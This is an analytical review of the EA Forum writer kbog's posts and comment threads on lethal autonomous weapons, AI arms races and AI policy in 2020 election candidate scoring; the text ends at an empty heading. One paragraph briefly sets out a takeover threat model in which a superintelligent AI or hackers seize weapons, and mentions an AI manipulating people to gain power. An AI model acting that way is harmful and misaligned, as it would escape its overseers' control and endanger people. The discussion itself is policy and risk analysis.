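# kbog on autonomous weapons, AI policy and AI safety donations

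## The 2017 post against banning autonomous weapons

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its main public discussion site is the EA Forum, where readers vote on posts and comments. Forum users debate lethal autonomous weapons (LAWs), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Software that proposes or ranks targets while a person gives the order to strike is a decision-support system, not a LAW.

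The forum contributor kbog, whose profile lists 935 comments, some as late as 2023, has written two long posts on autonomous weapons. According to the first post, which is signed Kyle Bogosian, kbog had served in a field artillery unit and had just begun work on a computer science research proposal for the Army Research Office, which funds research for the US Army. kbog disclosed the proposal in a note at the end and wrote that it had not affected opinions held "for a while".

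kbog wrote *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) in response to an appeal to the United Nations. On 20 August 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, published *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). Elon Musk and more than 100 other founders of robotics and AI companies signed it, warning of a "third revolution in warfare" and asking governments to find some protection against it. The word "ban" appears in the accompanying press release, FLI's *Killer robots* (2017), and in the headlines, but not in the letter. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, noticed the difference and called the letter "more circumspect". kbog, working from a Guardian report, took the appeal as a request for a ban.

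### The argument of the post

Despite the post's broad title, kbog asked only that effective altruists not spend effort on stopping LAWs, and complained in part that FLI had put "nontrivial effort" into collecting and publishing views against them. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017), an article on FLI's site, is an example of what kbog meant. Some people in the movement wanted to go further. When the letter came out, Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, asked whether a public movement should press governments on the issue, since keeping lethal weapons away from an AI smarter than people seemed "a really, really big deal".

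Philosophers have debated whether killing by machine is wrong in itself because a machine lacks moral agency or judgement. kbog gave this debate little room, assuming that most readers were consequentialists, who judge acts and policies only by their results. kbog's one reply used the example of artillery. An officer sees an enemy position, perhaps with the help of intelligence that other people have analysed, and has an artillery observer request fire. A fire direction center checks the coordinates to avoid hitting civilians or friendly troops. If it approves the request, it passes the firing angle to the gun line, and the gun crews fire. Superiors have set the permissions and procedures in advance, and nobody in the process works out whether the killing is moral. kbog thought infantry were not very different, because they often fire at positions rather than individuals and memorise rules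 of engagement, which kbog described as "an algorithm" for when a soldier may use deadly force.

According to kbog, blame works the same way for LAWs as for soldiers. When soldiers kill innocent people by mistake, the blame often falls on the commander who had the wrong procedures in place, and when a LAW does so, it can fall on the engineer or programmer for the same reason. kbog argues that if killing by machine is immoral because it lacks individual deliberation, then killing by soldiers is hardly better, and there is no reason to mind replacing soldiers with machines.

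This description of how armies kill is hard to fault. Geoffrey Miller, one of the commenters, agreed that the fair comparison is with soldiers as armies actually train them, not with idealized soldiers who reason like philosophers. The argument about blame is weaker. A commander answers to military law, knows the war at hand and can quickly change a bad procedure, whereas a programmer may have finished work years before the war in which the weapon goes wrong. It is not obvious that any court would treat the two alike.

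Most of the post is about consequences, starting with the moral hazard argument that governments will start more wars, and more civilians will die, if their own soldiers are no longer at risk. kbog found the logic "a little bit gross" because it requires ordinary soldiers to die to restrain politicians, and because it would seem to count against body armor and medics too. But kbog accepted that a consequentialist has to take the argument seriously. If a government minds losing a machine as much as losing an equally capable soldier, kbog reasoned, using machines would not change its willingness to fight. If machines fight better than soldiers but cost more, the government may go to war less often to preserve them. The moral hazard argument works only if governments mind losing soldiers much more than losing machines, and kbog conceded that there was good reason to think they do.

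kbog drew on an undergraduate paper that modelled the expected utility of war, meaning what a government can expect to gain from fighting minus what it can expect to lose. The paper used Eckhardt's 1989 figure that civilians make up half of the dead in war. In its model, the effect of robots on total casualties depends on how much worse a government considers losing a human army than losing comparable machines. The spread of robots increases casualties if that difference is more than one third of the total cost of the war, and reduces them if it is less.

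kbog stated the result in the post and left the working to the paper, but it is easy to see why some such threshold exists. Robots do two things at once: they take soldiers out of the line of fire, and they make war cheaper to choose. If half of the dead are civilians, then replacing every soldier on both sides would halve the deaths in a given war, supposing that the civilian toll stayed the same, and wars would have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. If civilians were 80 percent of the dead, a rise of only a quarter in the number of wars would cancel the gain. A good deal therefore rests on the 50 percent figure, and casualty figures come up again in the 2019 review.

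kbog's own reading of the model was modest. It "could go either way", with robots doing more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions and peacekeeping, presumably because the lives of its own troops are a large part of what an intervening government stands to lose. kbog then put the burden of proof on the other side: anyone who wants the movement to work against LAWs needs a clear case that they would increase total casualties, and there is none. A more cautious reader could put the burden on those who want to introduce a new way of killing, and nothing in the model settles which of them is right. Nor has later research settled the factual question. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) starts from the observation that unmanned weapons might make leaders readier to use lethal force, but that the size of the effect "remains unclear".

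kbog's other answer to the moral hazard argument needs no model. A vehicle that a person steers from far away spares soldiers just as well as one that steers itself. If governments want to protect their troops and a treaty forbids LAWs, they will buy remote-controlled machines, and the temptation to go to war will be much the same. This seems right, and it is probably the best single point in the post, though it has a cost for kbog's side. If remote control gives governments the temptation without autonomy, it also gives soldiers the protection without autonomy, so that saving soldiers' lives is not much of a reason to want LAWs in particular.

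On escalation, kbog argued that militaries will let machines make battlefield decisions only after judging them competent, and that such machines would probably avoid errors at least as well as people do. kbog acknowledged that machines react faster, so a tense encounter could turn violent sooner, but argued that a clash that destroys only machines has less "political sting" because one government can pay another for lost equipment but not for dead soldiers.

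Another fear is that LAWs will set off an AI arms race and that safety will suffer. kbog replied that faster progress in AI would help against other dangers and bring forward a better future, and that military demand adds little to the existing competition among companies and governments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, would have so many uses that restricting one or two of them would hardly slow its development. So far as kbog could tell, no military was at the cutting edge of machine learning in 2017. kbog added that if states are arming out of fear of each other, campaigners will probably fail, since arms control seems to work only for weapons that are not vital to national security. This last argument is about the odds of success, so it would hold even if LAWs were terrible. It also fits poorly with the claim that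 military demand matters little, because weapons vital enough to defeat arms control would presumably add a good deal to the race.

The remaining worry was that hackers or a hostile AI could seize the weapons. kbog answered that a superintelligent AI would have plenty of other routes to power, such as manipulating people or building its own robots, and that disarming the world in advance is not a usual strategy for AI safety. kbog also argued that a machine able to reason about military rules as well as a soldier would be about as suspicious of strange orders. In the nearer term, LAWs would be no easier to subvert than fighter jets or power plants. Someone could already kill many civilians by changing the target coordinates in a guided bomb, but this rarely happens because militaries harden their equipment and make it hard to access.

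The post described one benefit of military AI, which is that it could serve as a testing ground for safety and reliability. kbog argued that people will demand these most from machines built to kill, with ethics panels and international watchdogs looking on. The standards developed there could then spread to AI in the rest of society. kbog wanted effective altruists to join in that testing and lobbying, and to give up the "foolhardy dream of banning valuable weaponry".

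### The dispute in the comments

The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page lists the post with 17 points and 22 comments. Several commenters called it well argued, but most of them disagreed with a large part of it.

The first objection came from a commenter who wrote that, within a decade, autonomous weapons could be by far the cheapest form of terrorism, and perhaps eventually the cheapest means of mass destruction. The commenter gave the example of insect-sized drones carrying toxins or small explosive charges. kbog answered that this sounded a lot more expensive than bullets, since "you can already kill someone for a quarter", and that if such drones did become cheap, counterterrorist organisations would have them too and could use them to find terrorists' workshops. kbog added that new military technology has seldom favored one type of group over another, because all sides adopt it. The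 commenter replied that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labor, which autonomy reduces, and that guns, explosives and nuclear weapons had each raised the number of civilians that a group of a given size could kill.

kbog did not answer this, and it is difficult to see how the price of ammunition could. A massacre with rifles needs many people willing to carry it out, while a swarm of drones might need very few. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the letter, had made the same point in the Future of Life Institute's press release, where he described "vast swarms of lethal microdrones" as new weapons of mass destruction. What remains of kbog's reply is the suggestion that defenders would gain as much as attackers, which may be true but needs more support than a general presumption about military history.

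The same commenter feared that as AI gained military importance, states would share less and find it harder to coordinate on safety. kbog replied that military AI would be secret but other AI work would not: "Cruise liners aren't less safe because militaries are secretive about warship design." kbog also cited a paper by Bostrom and Armstrong in which uncertainty about rivals' capabilities makes a race to build AI safer. The cruise liner comparison may well be sound, but it somewhat weakens the testing-ground argument. If civilian shipbuilders learn nothing from secret warships, it is unclear how civilian AI developers would learn about safety from secret weapons.

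In a longer exchange, a commenter warned of a military version of the 2010 "flash crash". In that crash, trading algorithms met conditions their designers had not anticipated, and the stock market fell by around 10 percent within minutes before recovering in less than an hour. The commenter argued that autonomous weapons might make fewer small errors than soldiers but raise the chance of a huge one, such as an accidental war between the United States and China that killed 100 million people before it stopped. The commenter proposed requiring a human to decide on, or at least approve, each killing, which would keep almost all of the weapons' benefit without the same risk.

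kbog replied that soldiers also fail in situations that do not match their training, and that militaries would not want machines that made serious errors much more often. kbog added that a war of that size would require automation all the way up to the command of a whole theater of war, which was "not going to happen anytime soon". The commenter objected that people have common sense in new situations and machines do not, and that an arms race could quickly push automation up to higher levels, as competition had done in finance. kbog answered that militaries had been slow to adopt such technology in the past. Gunsmiths in Germany made matchlock revolvers in the 16th century, but armies did not widely adopt repeating firearms until the 19th. Automatic tank loaders had existed for more than half a century, and most industrialised nations still did not use them. In the 70 years since the Second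 World War, tank crews had shrunk from 6 to 4 and destroyer crews from 350 to 250, which kbog called "not very fast".

These are good examples of how slowly armies replace people inside the vehicles and ships they already have. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of unmanned weapon, and weaker still about software, which was the subject of the comparison with finance. kbog's point about adoption also does not fully answer the objection. A military can compare the everyday error rates of soldiers and machines before it buys, but it cannot observe how its machines will behave against an enemy's machines in a crisis that has never happened. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, has since raised the same worry, which he calls "flash war", with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism.

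On human approval, kbog denied that any such line could be drawn, asking whether a person must approve each potentially lethal shot or may give ordinary fire orders, as a commander does with subordinates. That is a fair question, and anyone drafting a treaty would have to answer it, but kbog's own artillery example contains one possible answer. The fire direction center approves a request for particular coordinates after checking who else might be there, and it does not approve each shell. A rule could require human approval at that level. There would be hard cases, as there are with most rules of war, but kbog did not explain why they would make this rule unworkable.

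Another argument in the comments was that more intelligent weapons are more dangerous, and that a superintelligence in military hands could be catastrophic even if it obeyed its makers perfectly. kbog answered that any superintelligence, whether built by a military, a company or a civilian government, would have a motive to neutralise its rivals. A later commenter described LAWs as the lowest and safest layer of military AI, below strategic planning, command of all of a country's forces, nuclear early warning, weapons design and cyberweapons, each of which could fail on a global scale. kbog did not respond, although the point partly supports the post's case against a ban, because if the worst risks lie in the upper layers, a campaign against LAWs focuses on the wrong systems.

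Lee Sharkey objected that the post dealt almost entirely with war between states. Sharkey wrote that autonomous weapons could remove a regime's need for any bargain with its own population, and "all dissent becomes easy to crush". A government that needs less approval at home might also go to war more readily. kbog agreed that the assumptions behind the expected utility model do not hold for conflicts within states, but doubted that this changed the main conclusions. In kbog's opinion, most violent resistance to governments in history had been unjustified, and peaceful resistance works better. kbog added that police rarely need lethal force against protesters and already have other equipment for crowds. Against an actual rebellion, kbog argued, a government needs intelligence and legitimacy in the eyes of the local population, for which autonomous weapons are "terrible". kbog also replied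 that governments often start wars abroad because they need popular support, as Argentina did over the Falklands.

Sharkey also objected that states unable to build such weapons or buy them from allies might change their alliances or turn to nuclear weapons. kbog could not think of a case in which new military technology had shifted alliances, and did not address the point about nuclear weapons. Sharkey argued that racing states would neglect safety measures that might spare civilians, and kbog replied that the same is true of ordinary weapons. Finally, Sharkey noted that many critics of LAWs want regulation rather than a ban, and that the post contained no argument against regulation. kbog agreed that regulation was not necessarily bad, and suggested, as a first instinct, that autonomous systems should follow the same laws of war as soldiers. Their views on regulation were closer than the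 post's title would suggest, and not far from the actual text of the letter. *Killer Robots Drive Concern but Odds of Ban Less Clear* (2017), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said that a careful reading of the letter did not show momentum building towards a ban.

Geoffrey Miller worried that autonomous weapons could enable dictatorship. A president who lost an election might refuse to leave while still holding the command codes of an invincible robot army. Miller argued that human soldiers and bodyguards have learned to respect election results and would escort the president out, but the robots would remove the bodyguards instead. He wondered whether citizens might hold cryptographic keys and vote on whom the weapons obey, but recognised that a majority could then turn them on a minority. kbog replied that machines able to organise and lead large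 formations would probably have general intelligence, so that "we can expect and demand that they have a decent moral compass". Another commenter asked why a group of narrow machines could not do this work without any of them having general intelligence, since kbog had said that soldiers already function as cogs. kbog answered that in that case it might be easier to give each machine ethical guidance within its narrow task.

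One commenter thought the politics of robot armies looked bad. kbog replied that fighter jets already outclass anything in private hands, and that 600 years ago a man-at-arms had little to fear from most peasant weapons. kbog added that revolutions do not depend on "sheer military force", and that if robots became cheap, ordinary people could have them too. Someone answered that jets still need several people to operate them, whose interests a ruler has to consider, whereas weapons that maintained and repaired themselves could leave a very small group in control. kbog did not reply. However, kbog had granted the central point to Sharkey: an army of AGI robots could let leaders put down a rebellion "without worrying about the loyalty of police and soldiers". kbog thought that by then people should simply make sure the machines had guidelines against killing their own people or supporting evil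 governments. kbog considered the problem real but "a little too far out and speculative to make plans around".

This was the only major objection that kbog set aside as too speculative, and the next commenter showed why it mattered to the rest of the argument. kbog had relied on research showing that peaceful resistance works better than violence. The commenter had read some of that research, including Erica Chenoweth's work, and recalled that it gives defection from the regime as one of the main reasons for success. A movement grows until it includes people the government depends on, and they stop doing their jobs. Robots would do the same only if somebody had built them to, and the commenter called relying on such a safeguard "a risky bet". The risk is greater when the government that owns the robots also sets their guidelines. The objection applies even without AGI, as long as machines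 can do enough of the work of soldiers and police. The commenter found the post persuasive in other respects, and reported moving somewhat away from an earlier position because of responses like kbog's. kbog did not answer the point about defection in the thread.

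## The 2019 review of risks and benefits

Two years after the first post, kbog returned to the subject with *On AI Weapons*, a much longer and more careful piece. The EA Forum dates it to 13 November 2019 and lists it with 10 comments and 76 points, more than four times the score of its predecessor. kbog drew three conclusions:

- LAWs are more likely to be a good development than a bad one, although a reader could reasonably stay neutral. Either way, effort spent opposing them is not justified.
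- Anyone who still opposes them should work directly for an international treaty instead of stirring up general hostility to LAWs in Western countries.
- The debate should move from accidents and moral dilemmas to the question of who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. kbog thought this both more important and more neglected.

The review sorts the possible effects of LAWs into responsibility for wrongful deaths, the frequency of war, the conduct of war, the development of AI in general, and conflict within states. A final part covers the side effects of campaigning. kbog justified the review by writing that there had been "no serious analysis" of whether LAWs would be a good development. A commenter found this remarkable, since it seemed to dismiss everything Stuart Russell had written. kbog apologised for the wording and explained that existing studies covered one or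 two problems, such as swarm terrorism, but none fully weighed the pros and cons. Even that claim was slightly too strong, because *The Future of War* (Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis, 2019) had already assessed the current arguments on both sides, though it addressed the narrower question of how to make warfare more ethical.

The review improved on kbog's 2017 argument about responsibility, which blamed the engineer or programmer for a faulty weapon. It listed more people who could be at fault: the commander who authorised LAWs in the wrong place, the officer who took too few precautions, negligent maintenance crews, the manufacturer, and the procurement staff who wrote bad requirements or never checked that the weapon met them. Most of these people are subject to military discipline. kbog conceded that operators may trust machines too much, but expected familiarity to reduce the problem.

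Tommaso, a commenter, asked for evidence that societies ever hold generals and manufacturers responsible, given that neither the cluster bombs dropped on Laos nor Agent Orange in Vietnam had led to major trials. kbog answered that what matters is whether LAWs would make accountability worse than it already is, and that the poor record "even suggests that we have nothing to lose". That is the right comparison, but the answer weakens the list of people a state could punish, because being able to punish them is no evidence that a state would.

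### How much more war would cancel the gain

For the moral hazard argument, kbog replaced the 2017 model with simpler arithmetic. If both sides replace every soldier with a machine and nothing else changes, total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1/c times as frequent, where c is the civilian share of war deaths before the replacement. Wars would have to become more than twice as frequent if that share were 50 percent, and more than 1.33 times as frequent if it were 75 percent. kbog thought even the smaller increase unlikely, because a country with a fully automated army would still expect many civilian deaths.

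The result depends on the share c. kbog had seen a newspaper report of a Red Cross study that put c at 91 percent for the later 20th century, but could not find the study and so collected figures for 11 recent wars. The four in the table show how widely the share varies. The last column applies the 1/c rule to kbog's figures.

| War | Civilian share of deaths | Frequency of war at which the gain disappears |
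|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% | about 300 times |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8–17% | about 6 to 12 times |
| Bosnia | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Kosovo | 73–84% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

These figures include only direct deaths. kbog acknowledged that damage to public health after the Gulf War may have brought the civilian toll in Iraq to several hundred thousand, but pointed out that sanctions and frozen conflicts also kill people slowly, so a fair count would include those deaths too. For future wars, kbog settled on 50 percent.

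Tommaso thought each war should count in proportion to its victims. kbog replied that the Iran-Iraq War, whose death toll is very uncertain, would then dominate the total, and that without it civilians would still be a minority. They are indeed 27 to 32 percent of the dead in kbog's figures for the other ten wars. However, those figures cover only the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 10,000 dead, and leave out the years of fighting that followed. Counting the whole Iraq War raises the civilian share to about 39 percent.

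A bigger problem is the assumption that both sides automate. In the wars that most worry Western critics, only one side would have the robots. kbog's figures for the Iraq War are 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatant deaths and 100,000 civilian deaths. If machines had replaced the fighters on both sides, such wars could have become 40 percent more frequent before total deaths rose. kbog did not calculate what happens if only the coalition automates. On the same figures, sparing the coalition's soldiers reduces total deaths from 139,800 to 135,000, so the gain would be cancelled if such wars became about 3.6 percent more frequent. Civilian deaths would also deter the intervening government less than kbog expected, since most of the civilians would be foreigners.

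kbog agreed that the moral hazard argument makes more sense for these wars, and had a separate answer for them, which was that more willingness to intervene might be a good thing. Fear of casualties had not prevented the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan. It had mainly cut short the stabilisation efforts that came afterwards, and kbog considered such efforts good "at least half the time". As evidence, kbog cited the growth of the Islamic State after American troops left Iraq in 2011, and surveys from 2006, 2007 and 2009 in which most Afghans supported the presence of foreign forces.

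One reader shared kbog's positive view of Western military influence but warned that an argument based on it was a "non-starter" in the circles that call for a ban. Tommaso disputed the view itself, arguing that the Islamic State might not have been able to expand if nobody had destabilised Iraq, and that the Taliban still controlled half of Afghanistan after twenty years of war. kbog replied that Iraq under Saddam Hussein could well have ended up like Syria, and that it was up to critics of AI weapons to show that such interventions harm the population.

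So kbog again put the burden of proof on the other side, and here a lot depends on it. With a margin of only 3.6 percent, LAWs are beneficial in foreign interventions only if the additional interventions do more good than harm. Stabilisation succeeds half the time, but this doesn't show that the interventions do more good than harm, because the failures may kill far more people than the successes save. kbog's arithmetic is fairly convincing for wars between modern armies, though.

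### Accidents and escalation

kbog expected LAWs to be reasonably careful with civilians because armies would have their own reasons to insist on it. No army will adopt a weapon that cannot tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, and a weapon that can do this should also be able to tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. The argument suits wars between uniformed armies. It is not much use against insurgents who dress like everyone else, and kbog did call counterinsurgency one of the hardest settings for AI. kbog also cited research by Lyall and Wilson, who found that mechanised forces do worse against insurgencies, and presumed that LAWs would alienate people in the same way. But kbog gave this little weight, since remote-controlled vehicles would probably be just as unpopular.

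The review works through only one example of accidents, the Phalanx, an automated gun that has defended ships at close range since 1980. kbog counted two people killed in accidents with it. To estimate the deaths it had prevented, kbog looked at four American ships that carried the gun and had fatal incidents. A missile hit one, a suicide bomber damaged another, and two collided with transport ships in 2017. These incidents killed 71 of about 1,000 crew members. kbog reasoned that if the ships had carried 18 manual turrets instead of their nine Phalanx guns, they would have needed 36 more gunners, about 2.5 of whom would have died at the same rate. kbog concluded that the Phalanx had more likely reduced deaths than increased them.

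The two totals differ by only half a death, so one more accident would reverse the result. The calculation also assumes that manual guns would have caused no accidents and protected the ships equally well. Still, it supports the modest point that a weapon which sometimes kills by mistake can save more lives than it takes, because fewer people have to be near the fighting. It is not evidence that machines make fewer errors than people, and it offers little evidence about civilians, who are seldom near a warship. It is also a weak argument for full autonomy, since a gun that aimed itself and waited for one sailor's approval would save nearly as many gunners.

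kbog did offer one reason to prefer autonomy to remote control: remote-controlled robots are probably easier to hack, because they depend on a channel that carries their orders.

kbog's view of escalation had changed since 2017, when kbog saw no reason to expect tense situations to become less stable. In the review, kbog accepted that the problem would probably get worse, since machines react faster and can behave badly in chaotic conditions. But kbog thought two things would lessen it. An enemy would hesitate to launch a surprise attack on forces that respond instantly, and a "flash" firefight often would not lead to war, just as a flash crash often does not lead to a recession. The first is a real benefit, but the second is less reassuring, because a war between nuclear powers would be so much worse than a recession that even a small chance of war matters a great deal.

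### Arms races and secrecy

kbog also gave more ground on the arms race. The review grants that racing would be expensive and would probably increase the risk from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. Against that, kbog set faster progress in useful AI, the high safety standards of military systems, and a theoretical result, already mentioned in the 2017 thread, that uncertainty about capabilities makes a race to AGI safer.

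The result comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

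The risk depends on what the teams know. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give a zero probability of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The probability is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everyone knows everything, so risk rises with knowledge, as kbog described. But with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the three figures are 50, 78 and 67 percent, and secrecy between rivals is more dangerous than openness. The order changes because a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, whereas a leader that can see its rivals cuts corners when one of them is close behind.

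Military secrecy hides a country's capability from its rivals but mostly not from itself. kbog's argument therefore depends on how the second figure compares with the third, and either can be higher. kbog's statement is right for bitter enemies, and perhaps kbog had such rivals in mind, but it is too general. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which rivals would need for any agreement to slow down.

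Later work has narrowed the result further. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In less decisive races openness helps, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology and also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The basic worry about racing has held up better, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites Armstrong and colleagues for the danger that an arms race will encourage programmers to loosen restraints. Without a dependable benefit from secrecy, the effect of LAWs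 on AGI looks somewhat worse than kbog judged.

### Whom the campaign weakens

kbog's next argument might make even readers who think LAWs are harmful doubt the campaign against them. Campaigners hope to discourage every country from building LAWs, but kbog argued that in practice they mostly influence engineers and academics in liberal democracies, the countries whose military strength kbog most wanted to preserve. kbog wanted the United States and its allies to be able to protect Eastern Europe from Russia and Taiwan from China, and thought that China might already win a war over Taiwan.

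The main example was Project Maven, a US military program that supplied targeting data for strikes under full human oversight. Maven was a decision-support system, not a LAW, but Google left it after a mass protest by employees, eleven of whom resigned. In another case, 57 scientists called for a boycott of a South Korean university over a research center for military AI, although the university denied that it would work on LAWs. kbog feared that such divisions could make a treaty less likely, because China and Russia would have less reason to accept limits if they expected to match or overtake a divided West.

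This argument is coherent and explains why kbog preferred quiet work on a treaty to public alarm, but the evidence for it is weak. The examples show that protest can embarrass a university or lead an army to lose a supplier, but not that any Western military fell behind as a result. kbog also acknowledged that a failed campaign for a ban might still lead to stricter safety and ethics standards for military AI, but thought that campaigning for those standards directly would work better.

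### Control at home

The 2017 post did not discuss domestic control of LAWs, and when commenters raised it, kbog put it aside as too speculative to plan for. It became the main recommendation in the review.

kbog did not see crime and terrorism as good reasons to ban lethal autonomous weapons (LAWs). A murderer with a drone can steer it himself, kbog pointed out. Autonomy would be more useful for killing large numbers of people, but terrorists seldom get hold of military software. The insurgents in Syria, for example, do not use the US Army's battle command system. kbog added that terrorists could adapt civilian technology anyway, so a ban on military LAWs would do little to stop them. This argument weakens the case for a ban, but attacks with cheap drones remain a concern.

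kbog was more concerned that a government could build LAWs that blindly obey the state or its leader, and order them to crush a rebellion that human soldiers and police would refuse to fight. In 2017, a commenter had raised the importance of defection but got no answer. In the review, kbog called this "a real issue" because soldiers who broke with the government had helped revolutions in Sudan and Armenia in 2018, and the police and military had made Evo Morales step down as president of Bolivia in 2019.

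kbog still saw reasons to doubt that revolutions would become much harder. Rebels could obtain AI too, and heavy-handed use of machines might turn more people against a regime. The most original of these reasons is that automation could leave a ruler with fewer people to call on. A gun crew can leave its gun and guard the presidential palace against a crowd, but an automated air defense system cannot. kbog also thought that many rebellions make things worse, so that stronger states would not always be bad. The review ends up undecided on whether the domestic effects would be good or bad on balance, but it judges the possible harms more severe than the possible benefits, and warns of a small chance of "serious autocracy".

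kbog was more optimistic about democide, the deliberate killing of unarmed people by a government's agents under its policy or orders. While disclaiming special knowledge of the history, kbog believed that the people who carried out the worst democides had rarely objected to their work, so obedient machines would change little. Machines would also not rape, take revenge or act on private prejudice, and kbog expected states with LAWs to be "a bit less democidal". This leaves out the matter of numbers. Even when few people refuse, a government has to recruit, pay and organise a great many killers. LAWs would reduce that need, for the same reason that they might let a small group of terrorists kill more people.

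kbog proposed a rule, "for the time being", that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people no matter what. kbog thought this feasible because even facial recognition in American policing is very controversial. That may be true in the United States, but the governments most likely to turn LAWs on their own people are the least likely to adopt the rule, and kbog had already written that autocracies might deploy LAWs without such restrictions. The rule would also need protection from whoever controls the weapons' software, or a leader planning a coup could remove it first.

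The most substantial comment on the review was about this part. The commenter agreed with about 95 percent of the review, called it nearly ready for a scientific journal, and urged kbog to submit it, but thought that kbog had badly underestimated the danger of LAWs in the hands of autocrats. The commenter argued that more stability for decent governments would not make up for this danger, because weak but decent governments could not afford enough LAWs and face fewer violent rebellions than tyrannies do. The commenter still did not want the West to give up LAWs, and saw well-behaved ones as a defense against the rogue LAWs that others would build.

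kbog disputed some of this, listing flawed democracies with recent unrest, such as Nigeria, India and Ukraine, and asking whether weak tyrannies would not also struggle to pay. But kbog made one important concession. Liberal states are less likely to use LAWs for internal policing, so the added stability does "appear likely to disproportionately accrue to bad regimes". The review had treated greater state stability as something that could as easily be good as bad. If most of it goes to bad regimes, that balance no longer holds, and the case for calling LAWs a good development overall is weaker than the review's first conclusion suggests.

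## Advice on AI policy and on where to donate

kbog's views on AI policy outside the military come mostly from a project to score the candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, and from the forum discussions around it. The danger at issue was existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI that people could not control was one possible source of it. kbog wrote less about this than about weapons and was much slower to recommend particular measures.

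### How much AI should count in a vote

The project began on 13 February 2019, when kbog's *A system for scoring political candidates* (2019) asked forum users to criticise a rough model. For each issue, the model set out which policy would do the most good and assigned a weight according to how much was at stake. It then combined a politician's marks on all the issues into one score. Immigration had a weight of 2 and education 0.01, so immigration counted 200 times as much. A month later, kbog's *Candidate Scoring System, Second Release* (2019) added each candidate's chances of winning, to estimate how much a change in the primary result would be worth.

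AI safety seems to have had no weight in the first draft. A commenter, Bluefalcon, thought it deserved some, even though candidates rarely mentioned it, and suggested scoring them on related questions, such as whether their policies would lead to an arms race with China. kbog thought this was "worth a shot" but called arms races one of the toughest topics. kbog wanted to first check whether reading lists on existential risk had enough solid policy arguments to judge candidates by.

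Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur running for the Democratic nomination, made the question more pressing because he had spoken about AI risk. In the early releases his score was positive but well below that of Senator Cory Booker. By June, the two were about level in *Candidate Scoring System, Fifth Release* (kbog, 2019). The main reasons were that kbog had corrected an excessive weight on farm animals and, after a small survey of effective altruists, had reduced the weight of work experience. Neither change concerned AI. The same release cut the weight of long-run issues as a whole from 5 to 4, because the weights were the most uncertain part of the model and had a large effect on the results.

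Later in 2019 a forum post, *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?*, suggested that people who give money to reduce existential risk might back Yang's campaign. It pointed to the effect of $7 million in advertising by another candidate, Tom Steyer, and gave Yang at least a 50 percent chance of beating Donald Trump if nominated. kbog replied, "If you are looking at presidential candidates, why restrict your analysis to AI alignment?" kbog rated Yang as one of the best candidates, partly for recognising AI risk. But kbog was already changing the scores because other commenters had argued that a president could do little about that risk. The changes put Pete Buttigieg slightly ahead among the Democrats.

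Yang fell further in kbog's *New and improved Candidate Scoring System* (2019), which was out by 12 November. kbog had moved weight from domestic technology policy to international relations, which kbog considered a better way to reduce existential risk. Bluefalcon had suggested a similar change in February. kbog offered to debate the weight of the "Emerging Tech" category with anyone who wanted it raised, but did not state the weight in the post.

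In January, kbog (2020) responded in *Candidate Scoring System recommendations for the Democratic presidential primaries* to readers who still preferred Yang because of AI. kbog wrote that it was very hard to say what a president should do about AI risk, and that Yang had almost no chance of winning. By kbog's calculation, AI was also no greater a threat than nuclear war or climate change, only more neglected, which "doesn't matter so much from the President's perspective".

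Effective altruists usually favor neglected problems because a donation goes further where little money has gone before. But a president affects every major issue, including those that already get plenty of attention, so kbog was right that a voter should not simply copy a donor's priorities. Still, the choice between candidates depends on how much they differ on each issue as well as how important it is. If two candidates have the same climate policy, a smaller issue on which they disagree matters more to the choice, and Yang stood out on AI. kbog's better argument is that nobody knew what a president should do about AI, which matters because a candidate's concern about a problem does little good without a useful way to act on it.

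Another commenter, MichaelStJules, thought the model took too narrow a view of what could go wrong with AI, because if people do not care about the welfare of artificial minds, the AGI they build may not either, and the resulting suffering could be enormous. MichaelStJules suggested giving more weight to policies that widen moral concern, especially those on farmed animals. kbog replied that growing wealth and security also tend to widen moral concern, but conceded that growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, so it matters that values improve first. kbog slightly raised the long-run weight of animal welfare but kept the "Emerging Tech" category confined to existential risk, preferring to count the danger of vast suffering under growth and progress. MichaelStJules pointed out that people usually class such suffering as an existential risk, and that it generally involves new technologies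 such as AI.

### What a president could do

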